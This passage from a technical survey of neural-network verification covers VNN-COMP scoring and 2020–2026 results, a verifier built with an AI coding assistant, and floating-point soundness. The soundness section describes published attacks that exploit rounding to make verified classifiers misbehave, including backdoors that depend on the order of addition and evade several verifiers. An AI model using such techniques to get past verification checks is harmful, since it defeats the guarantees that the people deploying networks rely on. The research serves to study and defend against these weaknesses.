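| NNV3, exact star | 8 / 3 / 9 | 9 / 3 / 8 | 32 / 15 / 3 | 58 s |
| NNV3, approximate star | 10 / 3 / 7 | 9 / 3 / 8 | 32 / 14 / 4 | 0.69 s |
| NNV3, relaxed star | 1 / 2 / 17 | 1 / 2 / 17 | 32 / 14 / 4 | 0.30 s |

The exact method timed out on 17 of the 40 ACAS Xu instances, so it proved slightly fewer properties within the time limit than the approximate star. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 result, in which NNV's exact method settled property 3 on all 45 networks in 23 minutes on an older computer. Tumlin and colleagues do not explain the difference. The MathWorks library could use only interval bounds for these properties, so it is a weak baseline here.

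Image classifiers were harder. On the 30 instances of the OVAL21 benchmark, the approximate star found ten counterexamples but proved no properties. On a small residual network for MNIST, NNV3 and the MathWorks library both proved the network robust on all 25 test images at every box size. As the boxes grew from 1/255 to 8/255, NNV3's time rose from 6 to 35 seconds, while the library's time, with DeepPoly, stayed at about 10 seconds.

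Tumlin and colleagues present their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility and concede that specialised tools may do better on particular benchmarks. They also write that NNV3 cannot yet handle attention, the central operation in transformers. However, VeriVITAL, the group that develops NNV, lists vision transformers among the supported networks on its *NNV* documentation site.

The group has also rewritten NNV in Python as n2v, which first entered the competition in 2026. It offers exact and approximate star sets, zonotopes and boxes, and solves linear programs in batches. It works directly with PyTorch, the library many researchers use to train their networks, and unlike NNV, it doesn't need a MATLAB licence.

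### A probabilistic mode

For networks too large for any of these methods, NNV3 and n2v can use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns errors measured on a sample into a guarantee about new cases. NNV3 draws random inputs from the input set and trains a simpler model to approximate the network. It measures the simpler model's errors on a second random sample, the calibration set, and enlarges that model's output set by a margin based on those errors. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, NNV3 reports that the property holds.

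This verdict is not a proof, because some inputs may have outputs outside the set. With the paper's settings, there is at least 99.9% confidence, over the choice of calibration set, that a new input has at least a 99.9% probability of producing an output inside the computed set. This guarantee assumes that the new input comes from the same distribution as the samples.

Each property needed a calibration set of 9,230 samples, a number that fits a short calculation. Suppose the margin is the second-largest error in the sample. It is too small only if at most one sample came from the 0.1% of inputs with the largest errors, and the probability of that is

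0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9,230 · 0.001 · 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.001.

The network y′ shows how such a guarantee can be true while the property is false. Its extra term affects only 1/80,000 of the input square, far less than the 0.1% that the guarantee does not cover. About 89% of calibration sets of this size would contain no point from that corner. The upper bound of the computed set could then be just above 2, and NNV3 would report that y′ stays below 2.5. The stated probability would be correct for random inputs, but it would not apply to inputs chosen by an attacker.

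Tumlin and colleagues tried the mode on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 instances at random, and NNV3 reported that all three properties hold, taking about two minutes for each. Because the time depends mainly on how fast the network runs, not on its number of unstable neurons, the mode can handle networks that the exact and approximate star methods cannot. If any step of an analysis uses conformal prediction, the final verdict is only probabilistic, even if every other step is sound.

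## What the VNN competition measured, 2020 to 2026

Most of the results so far come from the tools' developers, who chose their own networks, machines and time limits. VNN-COMP runs the tools on the same tasks under the same rules, so it is the best available comparison of verifiers. However, the ranking depends heavily on how the organisers add up the points.

### The rules

The organisers run every tool themselves on machines rented from Amazon's cloud service. Each team picks one of three machines that cost the same. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Networks are supplied as ONNX files, a format that most machine learning software can export, and properties as VNN-LIB files. Each team also supplies scripts that install its tool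 and run it on an instance without human help.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and these limits can total at most six hours. A benchmark could have, for example, six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers did not enforce the cap strictly in 2026, when the limits totalled 15 hours for one benchmark and 11.5 hours for another.

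A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong verdict costs 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. If a tool has p points on a benchmark and the best tool has p*, its score there is

100 · max(0, p) / p*,

and its final score is the sum over all benchmarks.

This scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, so an instance counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. In 2026, the smallest regular benchmark was cersyve, with 12 instances about safety certificates for control systems, and the largest was safenlp, with 1,080 instances about small networks that classify sentences. A correct answer was worth 8.3 points of the final score on cersyve and 0.09 on safenlp.

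One wrong verdict cancels fifteen correct ones, but a benchmark score can't fall below zero. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 963 of the safenlp instances but scored zero on that benchmark because its penalties outweighed the points it earned. Without the penalties, it would have scored 89.2 there, for a total of 1,814.7, and finished third instead of fourth, 1.1 points ahead of PyRAT.

The teams that enter tools also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one team but fewer than half do. Each track has its own ranking.

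### Winners and changes since 2020

According to the organisers' website, VNN-COMP, the series goes back to a workshop in 2019. The first competition, in 2020, had no overall ranking. α,β-CROWN has won every year since.

| Year | Teams | Winner | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | 12, then 11 | α,β-CROWN | ONNX and VNN-LIB become the standard formats |
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN | penalty for a wrong verdict rises to 150 points |
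| 2024 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | regular and extended tracks |
| 2025 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | no more bonus for speed |
| 2026 | 11 | α,β-CROWN | VNN-LIB 2.0, stricter checks of counterexamples |

Second place has changed more often. Marabou took it in 2023, NeuralSAT in 2025 and Vibecheck, a newcomer, in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues report that one of the eight teams in 2025 withdrew during the evaluation, which left seven tools in the ranking. They also considered another scoring method, under which NNV and nnenum would have swapped fifth and sixth place. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools because the Stony Brook University team entered both nnenum and Vibecheck, and the Vanderbilt team entered both NNV and n2v.

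Since the speed bonus ended, a tool only has to finish within the time limit, so the scores are a poor guide to how long a user would have to wait. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2026, PyRAT took 1.3 seconds and NNV took 19.3, and both earned ten points.

The competition grew from 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in 2025 to 24 regular and 6 extended in 2026. The 2026 report lists 24 regular benchmarks in its statistics and results, but labels seven of them as extended in its overview of applications. That overview divides its 25 benchmarks into 16 regular and 9 extended, the same split as in 2025, so the organisers probably carried the labels over from that year. If so, 23 of the 24 regular benchmarks had appeared in some form in 2025, giving developers at least a year to work on them.

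### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 instances. The table lists each tool's final score and the number of instances it solved, divided into proofs and counterexamples.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
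| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and had the full 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it left open, 190 belong to five benchmarks about image classifiers. It also won the extended track, where it solved all 245 instances.

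α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck was 65.4 points, and more than half of that came from a single benchmark, which tests whether small changes to a photograph can mislead networks that recognise traffic signs. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, and the scaling turned this difference of 14 instances into 38.9 points. On safenlp, the same difference would have produced a gap of 1.3 points.

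Eight tools differed much less in how many counterexamples they found (963 to 1,182) than in how many proofs they produced (544 to 1,982). A fairly ordinary attack could have found most of the counterexamples that any tool found. The methods in the previous four sections matter for the instances where an attack finds nothing.

A tool's rank also depends heavily on how many benchmarks it enters. Bright, from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV but finished two places lower. It supports only ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, and it entered 11 benchmarks, averaging 91 points per benchmark. NNV entered 19 and averaged about 60. Someone with an ordinary ReLU network might be better off with Bright despite its lower rank.

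A single tool can also lower every other tool's score, because scores on each benchmark are scaled to the top tool's points. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT earned 2,000 points, which left α,β-CROWN with a scaled score of 61.5. No tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, so nothing in the results contradicts ACT's proofs. ACT's lead over α,β-CROWN on one of the harder benchmarks is still surprising, since ACT finished tenth overall and solved only a quarter of the instances on the cifar100 image classifiers.

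Agate's score of zero was due more to a bug than to a weak method. Its developer, David Shriver, submitted an early version in which a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it output.

### ACAS Xu, nine years on

The ACAS Xu benchmark allows a comparison between the competition and the first experiments. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

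The difference from Reluplex is largest for what appears, from the order of the published running times, to be property 1. PyRAT proved it on each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds, while Reluplex had needed 110 hours for 41 of them.

Faster machines account for some of this, but a graphics processor was not essential. nnenum solved 183 of the instances without one.

Nine of the thirteen tools solved at least 95% of the benchmark, so it no longer distinguishes good verifiers well. The number of instances proved has also levelled off, with α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each proving 139 in 2026, at most two more than in 2024. Results on networks this small are also weak evidence about networks many times larger.

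### How far a simple tool gets

SuperSimple, the deliberately simple baseline, finished ninth, ahead of four tools. It searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, computes bounds with CROWN and then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. Kaulen wrote it partly for users who lack the expertise to configure a leading verifier, and ran it on the machine without a graphics processor.

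It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%. More than half of these were in safenlp, and without that benchmark the share falls to 32%.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The two tools found equally many counterexamples on eight benchmarks, including safenlp, where each found 662. SuperSimple's attack found none of the counterexamples in a set designed to hide them from such attacks, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

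Kaulen also meant the tool to expose benchmarks that have become too easy. On malbeware, where networks classify malware, it solved 149 of 150 instances, more than NNV, CORA or PyRAT. On the CORA team's set of image classifiers with short time limits, it solved 147 of 180, against 152 for the two leading tools. Neither benchmark can measure much further progress. The second still has 28 instances that no tool solved, but these are too few, or too hard, to distinguish the leading tools.

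Trying simple methods first also takes little compute. A user who gets an answer from an attack or a quick bound doesn't need a complete search, regardless of how the complete tools rank.

### A verifier written with a coding assistant

Vibecheck came second in both tracks in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call the program "vibe-coded", a common term for software that an AI system writes from a person's instructions.

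Vibecheck mostly uses familiar methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope optimisation. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". It scored the full 100 points on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and none of its verdicts was penalised. nnenum, the older tool from the same group, finished eleventh.

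This is good evidence that programming is no longer a large obstacle to building a competitive verifier. It is weaker evidence that someone with less experience than Bak could build one, because he has developed verifiers for years and is one of the competition's two general chairs, so he knew which methods were worth combining. The methods were also published, the leading tool's code was public, and most of the benchmarks were old. An assistant that can get immediate feedback on every change by running its program on thousands of known tasks has a much easier job than one working on a new problem with no benchmark.

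It is also unclear how well the tool would do on networks outside the competition. This is true of every entrant, but the doubt is greater for a program its developers built from scratch in two months with these benchmarks available.

### What the scores leave out

The proposers of several benchmarks deliberately removed the easy instances, so a solved share of 94% does not mean that α,β-CROWN can settle 94% of the questions a user might ask. For cifar100 they dropped every image that plain CROWN could certify, and they filtered tinyimagenet similarly. SuperSimple therefore proved nothing on either benchmark, although simple bounds would succeed on some unfiltered images. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed the images that a CROWN-like method certified easily and those on which an attack succeeded.

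The clearest example is the set of image classifiers that Kaulen contributed in 2026. He had already run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions, and he chose among them by how long the tool had taken. For each of six networks, he picked two questions that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Questions that had timed out therefore made up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original 60,000. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60 chosen questions under a shorter time limit. The networks and the tool were the same, and the choice of questions accounted for most of the difference in the share solved.

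Selection can also favour properties with counterexamples. In the benchmark of two-level lattice networks, the proposer acknowledges that the way he drew the output conditions at random has this effect.

At least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks came from teams or developers with a tool in the 2026 competition, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the results show no sign that it decided the ranking. α,β-CROWN missed the top score on only three benchmarks, all proposed by its own team.

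Tuning probably matters more. Developers can choose different settings for each benchmark. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the vote on benchmarks for 29 May and the deadline for the tools' scripts for 30 June, which left developers a month to adjust their tools to the selected benchmarks. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to finalise their settings before the organisers released the final test sets. Developers could therefore tune for a type of network and property, but not for the exact instances.

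A user with a new network gets no such tuning from the developers. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. NeuralSAT's developers run it without tuning, which puts it at a disadvantage in the competition but makes its score a better guide to what a new user could expect. Ladner and colleagues include less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

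Scores from different years are not comparable either. The highest possible total is 100 times the number of benchmarks, so it rises whenever the organisers add one. Each score is also relative to that year's best tool, so if every tool solved twice as many instances, the scores would stay the same. Ladner and colleagues propose a fixed set of scored benchmarks to track progress across years.

A ranking also does not show how well tools complement each other. On cifar100, NNV proved 93 properties and found 12 counterexamples, while PyRAT proved 88 and found 31. Running both would settle at least 124 of the 200 instances, more than either tool settled alone. α,β-CROWN settled 160, so the combination is mainly useful to someone who cannot run α,β-CROWN. Another tool can still add to α,β-CROWN's results. On tinyimagenet, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 38, so Vibecheck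 found at least one that α,β-CROWN missed.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

The competition can only test properties that its file format can express. VNN-LIB 1.0 used a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard language for logic solvers. Each file specifies limits on the network's inputs and the outputs that would make an input a counterexample.

The format had no precise grammar or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and tools differed slightly in which files they accepted. More seriously, a file could describe only one run of one network and could not relate the output to the input through a linear formula.

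Proposers got around this by changing the network. One benchmark concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its property requires the output y to stay close to a linear function of the input x:

Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u.

This could not be written in the file format, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs straight to the end of the network, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. The constraints in a benchmark about power grids contain sines and cosines, which the format also lacked, so its proposers made the network calculate the violations.

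Verifiers then prove a property of the enlarged network. If the added layers contain a mistake, a correct proof can fail to establish the intended property.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and type checking, and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one file. Parsers exist for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. The small network f from the earlier sections shows what becomes possible:

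- f(x) ≥ x₁ compares an output with an input.
- f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′₁ ≥ x₁ and x′₂ = x₂ compares two runs of the same network, and expresses monotonicity in x₁.
- |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.1 compares two networks, for example an original and a compressed version.

The last kind of property matters when a developer shrinks a network that has already passed its tests. A proof that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.1 would let the developer apply an output bound from the original network to the smaller one, after loosening it by 0.1.

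All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 were available in the new format, but tools could use the old files if the new ones contained an unsupported construct. Four of the six extended benchmarks existed only in the new format. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

Two of those four use the ACAS Xu networks. The first tests monotonicity on 31 of them. All 50 of its properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to every one, while CORA found 47. Attacks were therefore enough to solve the whole benchmark, so it did not measure how well the tools can prove monotonicity when it holds.

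The other, isomorphic_acasxu, is a better test of how well tools can prove properties. Its name suggests that it compares networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, 46 of them with a proof. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28, and no other tool solved any. On the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, the same four tools' proof counts had differed by at most two.

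## When a "proved" verdict can be wrong: rounding, software bugs and proof checking

The usual argument that a verifier is sound assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers and that the verifier has no bugs. In practice, both run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so a "proved" verdict that holds for the real-number version of the network may not hold for the version that runs on a device. Bugs in the verifier can also make the verdict wrong for the real-number version.

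### The order of addition

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, it can store only every second whole number. The exact sum 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of these, and standard rounding turns it back into 2⁵³. As a result,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Over the real numbers both are 1. A neuron may add up hundreds of terms, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs the network processes at once. The differences are usually tiny, but a network can amplify them. Suppose the small network with two inputs has a modified output:

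ŷ = y + 1 − (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³).

In exact arithmetic, the bracket equals 1, so ŷ equals y and stays below 2.5. A computer that evaluates the bracket from left to right gets 0, so ŷ reaches 3 and the running network violates the property even though the proof is correct.

### Certified images that PyTorch misclassifies

A carefully chosen input can also make an ordinary network violate a proved property. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for images that a verifier had certified as safe but the network misclassified when run in PyTorch. They trained small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist attacks and checked them with MIPVerify, the integer programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. MIPVerify relies on Gurobi, a solver that computes in floating point.

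The researchers first dimmed a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it, so that a further brightness change of about one ten-millionth would have made certification fail. They then used MIPVerify to find the point in the box of allowed perturbations around the image that came closest to changing the classifier's answer. Starting from that point, they repeatedly made random changes of at most two ten-millionths per pixel, keeping those that brought the network, as run in PyTorch, closer to an error.

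Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, 320 cases in all. They found an image that contradicted the certificate in 82 cases, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. The search succeeded in half of the cases with Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors. In 18 cases, PyTorch misclassified the point from MIPVerify before any random changes.

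The 82 cases do not measure how often a proof fails on an ordinary photograph, because every image had been adjusted until MIPVerify could only just certify it. The risk is greater where an attacker can choose both the starting image and the change to it.

Loose bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions, because its bounds need a wider margin. This protection disappears if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that, over the real numbers, stays just below its switching point for every input in the box. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off, but in all five implementations they found inputs where rounding switched it on. Later layers can multiply such an error by ten million, making it as large as a normal class score.

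For the same reason, they reject the obvious fix of verifying a slightly larger box than necessary. A margin wide enough for one network may be too narrow for another that amplifies rounding errors.

### Networks that change after deployment

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the network's output in exact real arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output the deployed network can produce.

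To test verifiers for the second kind, they planted backdoors in an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The added neurons compute sums much like the bracket in ŷ. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or drops to 0.11% accuracy.

Two of the five altered networks are sensitive to the number format, one failing in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in 64-bit. The other three, Order1 to Order3, are sensitive to the order of addition. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, Order1 had an accuracy of 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% when it classified them in batches of ten. On an ordinary processor with Flux, another machine learning library, its accuracy was high for single images and low for batches.

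Szász and colleagues ran the three order-dependent networks in eight environments and tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups, using 100 images.

| Network | Environments where it fails | Verifier set-ups that detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

None of the ten set-ups detected the backdoor that depends on the number format. They included β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly and MIPVerify.

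The Order3 result is open to the objection that its backdoor never switched on, so a verifier that missed it was still right about all eight environments. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. The format result is harder to dismiss because both formats are in common use.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so they provide little evidence about honestly trained ones. They matter to anyone who relies on a proof when accepting a network from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zombori and colleagues, who exploited numerical errors in complete verifiers.

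### Outward rounding and its limits

The standard protection is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the interval always contains the real-number result. If the verifier evaluates the bracket in ŷ from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2], which contains both the true value 1 and the 0 that a computer would get in that order.

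If the verifier subtracts first, no step needs rounding and the interval is [1, 1]. This is correct over the real numbers, but it excludes the 0 that a device may produce by adding in the other order. Szász and colleagues proved that, in general, outward rounding covers the floating-point result if the verifier follows the same order as the deployed network, but may not if the order differs. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not solve this problem. They suspect that finding a safe order is NP-hard.

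Outward rounding needs little extra computation, but the proof covers only one way of running the network. The user has to fix the number format and the order of operations, and the verifier has to reproduce both. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format would invalidate the guarantee or require a different analysis.

PyRAT's developers are among the few who claim floating-point soundness. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the claim is unrestricted, and PyRAT ran without a GPU that year. The claim that Ladner and colleagues reproduce a year later covers only CPUs, but PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, so the claim may not apply to its 2026 results.

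Computing with exact fractions would eliminate rounding, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that runs networks this way. A proof in exact arithmetic does not guarantee how a network will behave when it runs in floating point.

They also suggest quantisation, which restricts weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any machine and with any order of operations. The developer has to train the network in this form, and in 2020 there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than on ordinary ones.

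### Checking counterexamples in 2026

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. Suppose one tool proves that the small network's output stays below 2.00005, and another submits the input (1, 0), where the output is 2. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample would also count as correct, even though the property holds.

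Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. The submitted input must meet its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any reported proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input avoids the 150-point penalty, but other tools' proofs are not refuted. In the example, the proof would stand and neither tool would lose points.

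It is less clear whether a near miss earns points, because Ladner and colleagues first reserve the regular score for exact counterexamples and then write that near misses received full points.

The reference program also rounds, so in a borderline case it can report a violation that doesn't exist in exact arithmetic. A tool that correctly proved the property would then lose points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed software setup makes such decisions reproducible, but the decisions still depend on that software.

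### What the error counts can tell

The organisers count "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The benchmark tables show where each tool's errors occurred.

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safenlp |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safenlp, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safenlp, 4 on three others |
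| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on dist_shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cgan |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The error category includes both false proofs and claims of a violation that lack a valid counterexample. Only a false proof makes a verifier unsound. Because a bug corrupted Agate's counterexamples, its 955 errors do not make it the least sound tool.

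Comparing the tools' results sometimes narrows down what went wrong. On nn4sys, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties and no tool found a counterexample, so Agate's one error there must have been an unsupported claim of a violation.

On safenlp, NeuralSAT may also have failed mainly on the counterexamples. SuperSimple found all 662 violations with a simple attack, so NeuralSAT probably found most of them too but submitted some inputs that failed the check. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its developers may not have adapted it to the stricter rule.

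ACT's errors are more worrying. The dist_shift benchmark tests a digit classifier on sheared images. Six tools proved 64 of its 72 properties and refuted the other eight. ACT also proved 64 but found only one counterexample, so its seven errors all concern false properties. Either ACT reported proofs of them or its counterexamples were invalid, but we can't tell which from the totals. The organisers have published each tool's result files, which list the individual answers.

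The errors also cluster, with 140 of the 180 not made by Agate occurring on safenlp. This looks more like a few specific faults than rounding errors scattered across many networks.

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v have no errors in this count, although it would miss any false proof that no tool refuted.

### Agreement and known answers

Agreement between verifiers would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but tools that share code can share its bugs. SuperSimple uses the bound propagation library written for α,β-CROWN, and Bright implements several of the same published methods. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright all list Gurobi among their requirements. Most tools also assume real-number arithmetic. In the experiment by Szász and colleagues, all ten set-ups missed the backdoor in Order3.

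The lack of a contradiction is even weaker evidence. No tool refuted any of ACT's 200 vision transformer proofs, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they filtered out most properties with counterexamples.

A benchmark with known answers avoids this problem. Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU from logical formulas, 50 that some assignment of true and false satisfies and 50 that none does. Take the formula "a or b, but not both", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can test it by computing

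y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1),

which is 1 if exactly one of the two is true and 0 if both or neither are. A fraction such as a = b = ½ would also give 1, so a second output rejects inputs between 0 and 1. A counterexample to the property is then an assignment that satisfies the formula. The 100 formulas have between 2 and 100 variables.

SoundnessBench uses hidden counterexamples to test for false proofs. Its 2026 version has 60 properties of two networks. Each cell below gives a tool's proofs, counterexamples and errors. A dash means the results list no answers from the tool.

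| Tool | SAT ReLU | SoundnessBench |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 45 / 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 39 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 13 / 8 |
| Bright | 50 / 50 / 0 | – |
| CORA | 50 / 49 / 1 | 14 / 0 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 / 50 / 0 | 14 / 7 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 / 34 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 0 |
| nnenum | 3 / 28 / 0 | – |
| ACT | 1 / 50 / 0 | – |
| Agate | 1 / 0 / 42 | – |
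| n2v | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 14 / 0 |
| NNV | 0 / 50 / 0 | – |
| SobolBox | 0 / 49 / 0 | – |

CORA's single error on SAT ReLU must concern a satisfiable formula, because it proved all 50 unsatisfiable ones. On SoundnessBench, no tool proved more than 14 properties, which suggests that the other 46 are false. CORA found no counterexamples to those 46, but it also made no errors, which is how a sound verifier should behave when its search fails.

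α,β-CROWN's error is on a benchmark from its own team. Without the penalty it would have had the top score there, since it found six more counterexamples than Vibecheck.

Few tools found many counterexamples on SoundnessBench. NeuralSAT's eight errors on that benchmark are therefore harder to attribute to bad counterexamples than those on safenlp, and false proofs are a real possibility.

Such benchmarks test only the parts of a verifier's code that they run. SAT ReLU networks have one hidden layer, and the 2026 SoundnessBench networks contain only standard layers with ReLUs, so neither would reveal a mistake in the code that handles a vision transformer's softmax. In 2026 the organisers had not yet used the known answers to decide which verifier was right, but they plan to explore this.

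ACT includes a check that needs no known answers. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether each neuron's value lies within the limits the verifier computed. A value outside these limits reveals a mistake, but the check misses any mistake that the samples don't trigger.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also output a certificate as evidence for each proof. A separate checker examines the certificate without repeating the search. The checker can be much shorter than the verifier, which makes it easier to inspect or even prove correct.

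The property that the small network's output stays below 2.5 needs only three closed cases. In the case where both ReLUs are active, a counterexample would have to satisfy

y ≥ 2.5, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), x₁ ≤ 1.

Following the certificate, the checker multiplies the last inequality by 2 and combines it with the others to get 2.5 ≤ y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which is impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every set of linear constraints with no solution. The checker confirms that each combination leads to a contradiction and that the cases together cover every on-off state.

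The proof checker rejects any invalid certificate that a bug in the search may produce. It can also use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the search don't invalidate the proof as long as the final contradiction holds.

The size of a proof certificate depends on how many cases the search has to close. A full certificate for Reluplex's proof of property 6 could have about half a million closed cases. The quadrotor proof with complete clipping went through 1.1 billion cases, so at one kilobyte per case its certificate would take up more than a terabyte. If a verifier uses bounds on hidden neurons to close a case, the certificate has to justify those bounds as well.

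Research on proof certificates has grown since Isac and colleagues published on proof production in 2022, with later work by Elboher and colleagues and by NeuralSAT's developers. Marabou 2.0 can already produce certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to supply them as a long-term goal for the competition.

The user still has to trust the checker, including the code that reads the network and the property. A certificate also applies only to the network's formula, and the running network can produce different outputs. For the altered network ŷ, a checker with exact arithmetic would accept a certificate that the output stays below 2.5, even though the output would reach 3 on some computers.

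## Verifying a network together with the system it controls: Verisig, NNV and their successors

Every proof described so far concerns a single pass through a network. A network that controls a car runs many times a second, and each output changes the next input, so whether the car keeps its distance depends on both the network and the car's physics. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and they call the plant and its controller, here the network, a closed loop.

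The methods for isolated networks do not extend easily to this problem. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) explains that solvers such as Reluplex and Gurobi work with piecewise-linear constraints, which cannot describe the nonlinear motion of most plants.

### The loop as a mathematical problem

The plant's state x is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. It changes according to a differential equation,

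ẋ = F(x, u),

where u is the control signal. The network f reads the state every T seconds and holds its output until the next reading:

u(t) = f(x(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k + 1)T.

A closed-loop property specifies a set of starting states, a time horizon, and either an unsafe set that the state must avoid or a goal set that it must reach. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, describe a procedure that alternates between the network and the plant:

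1. Enclose every output the network can give for the current set of states.
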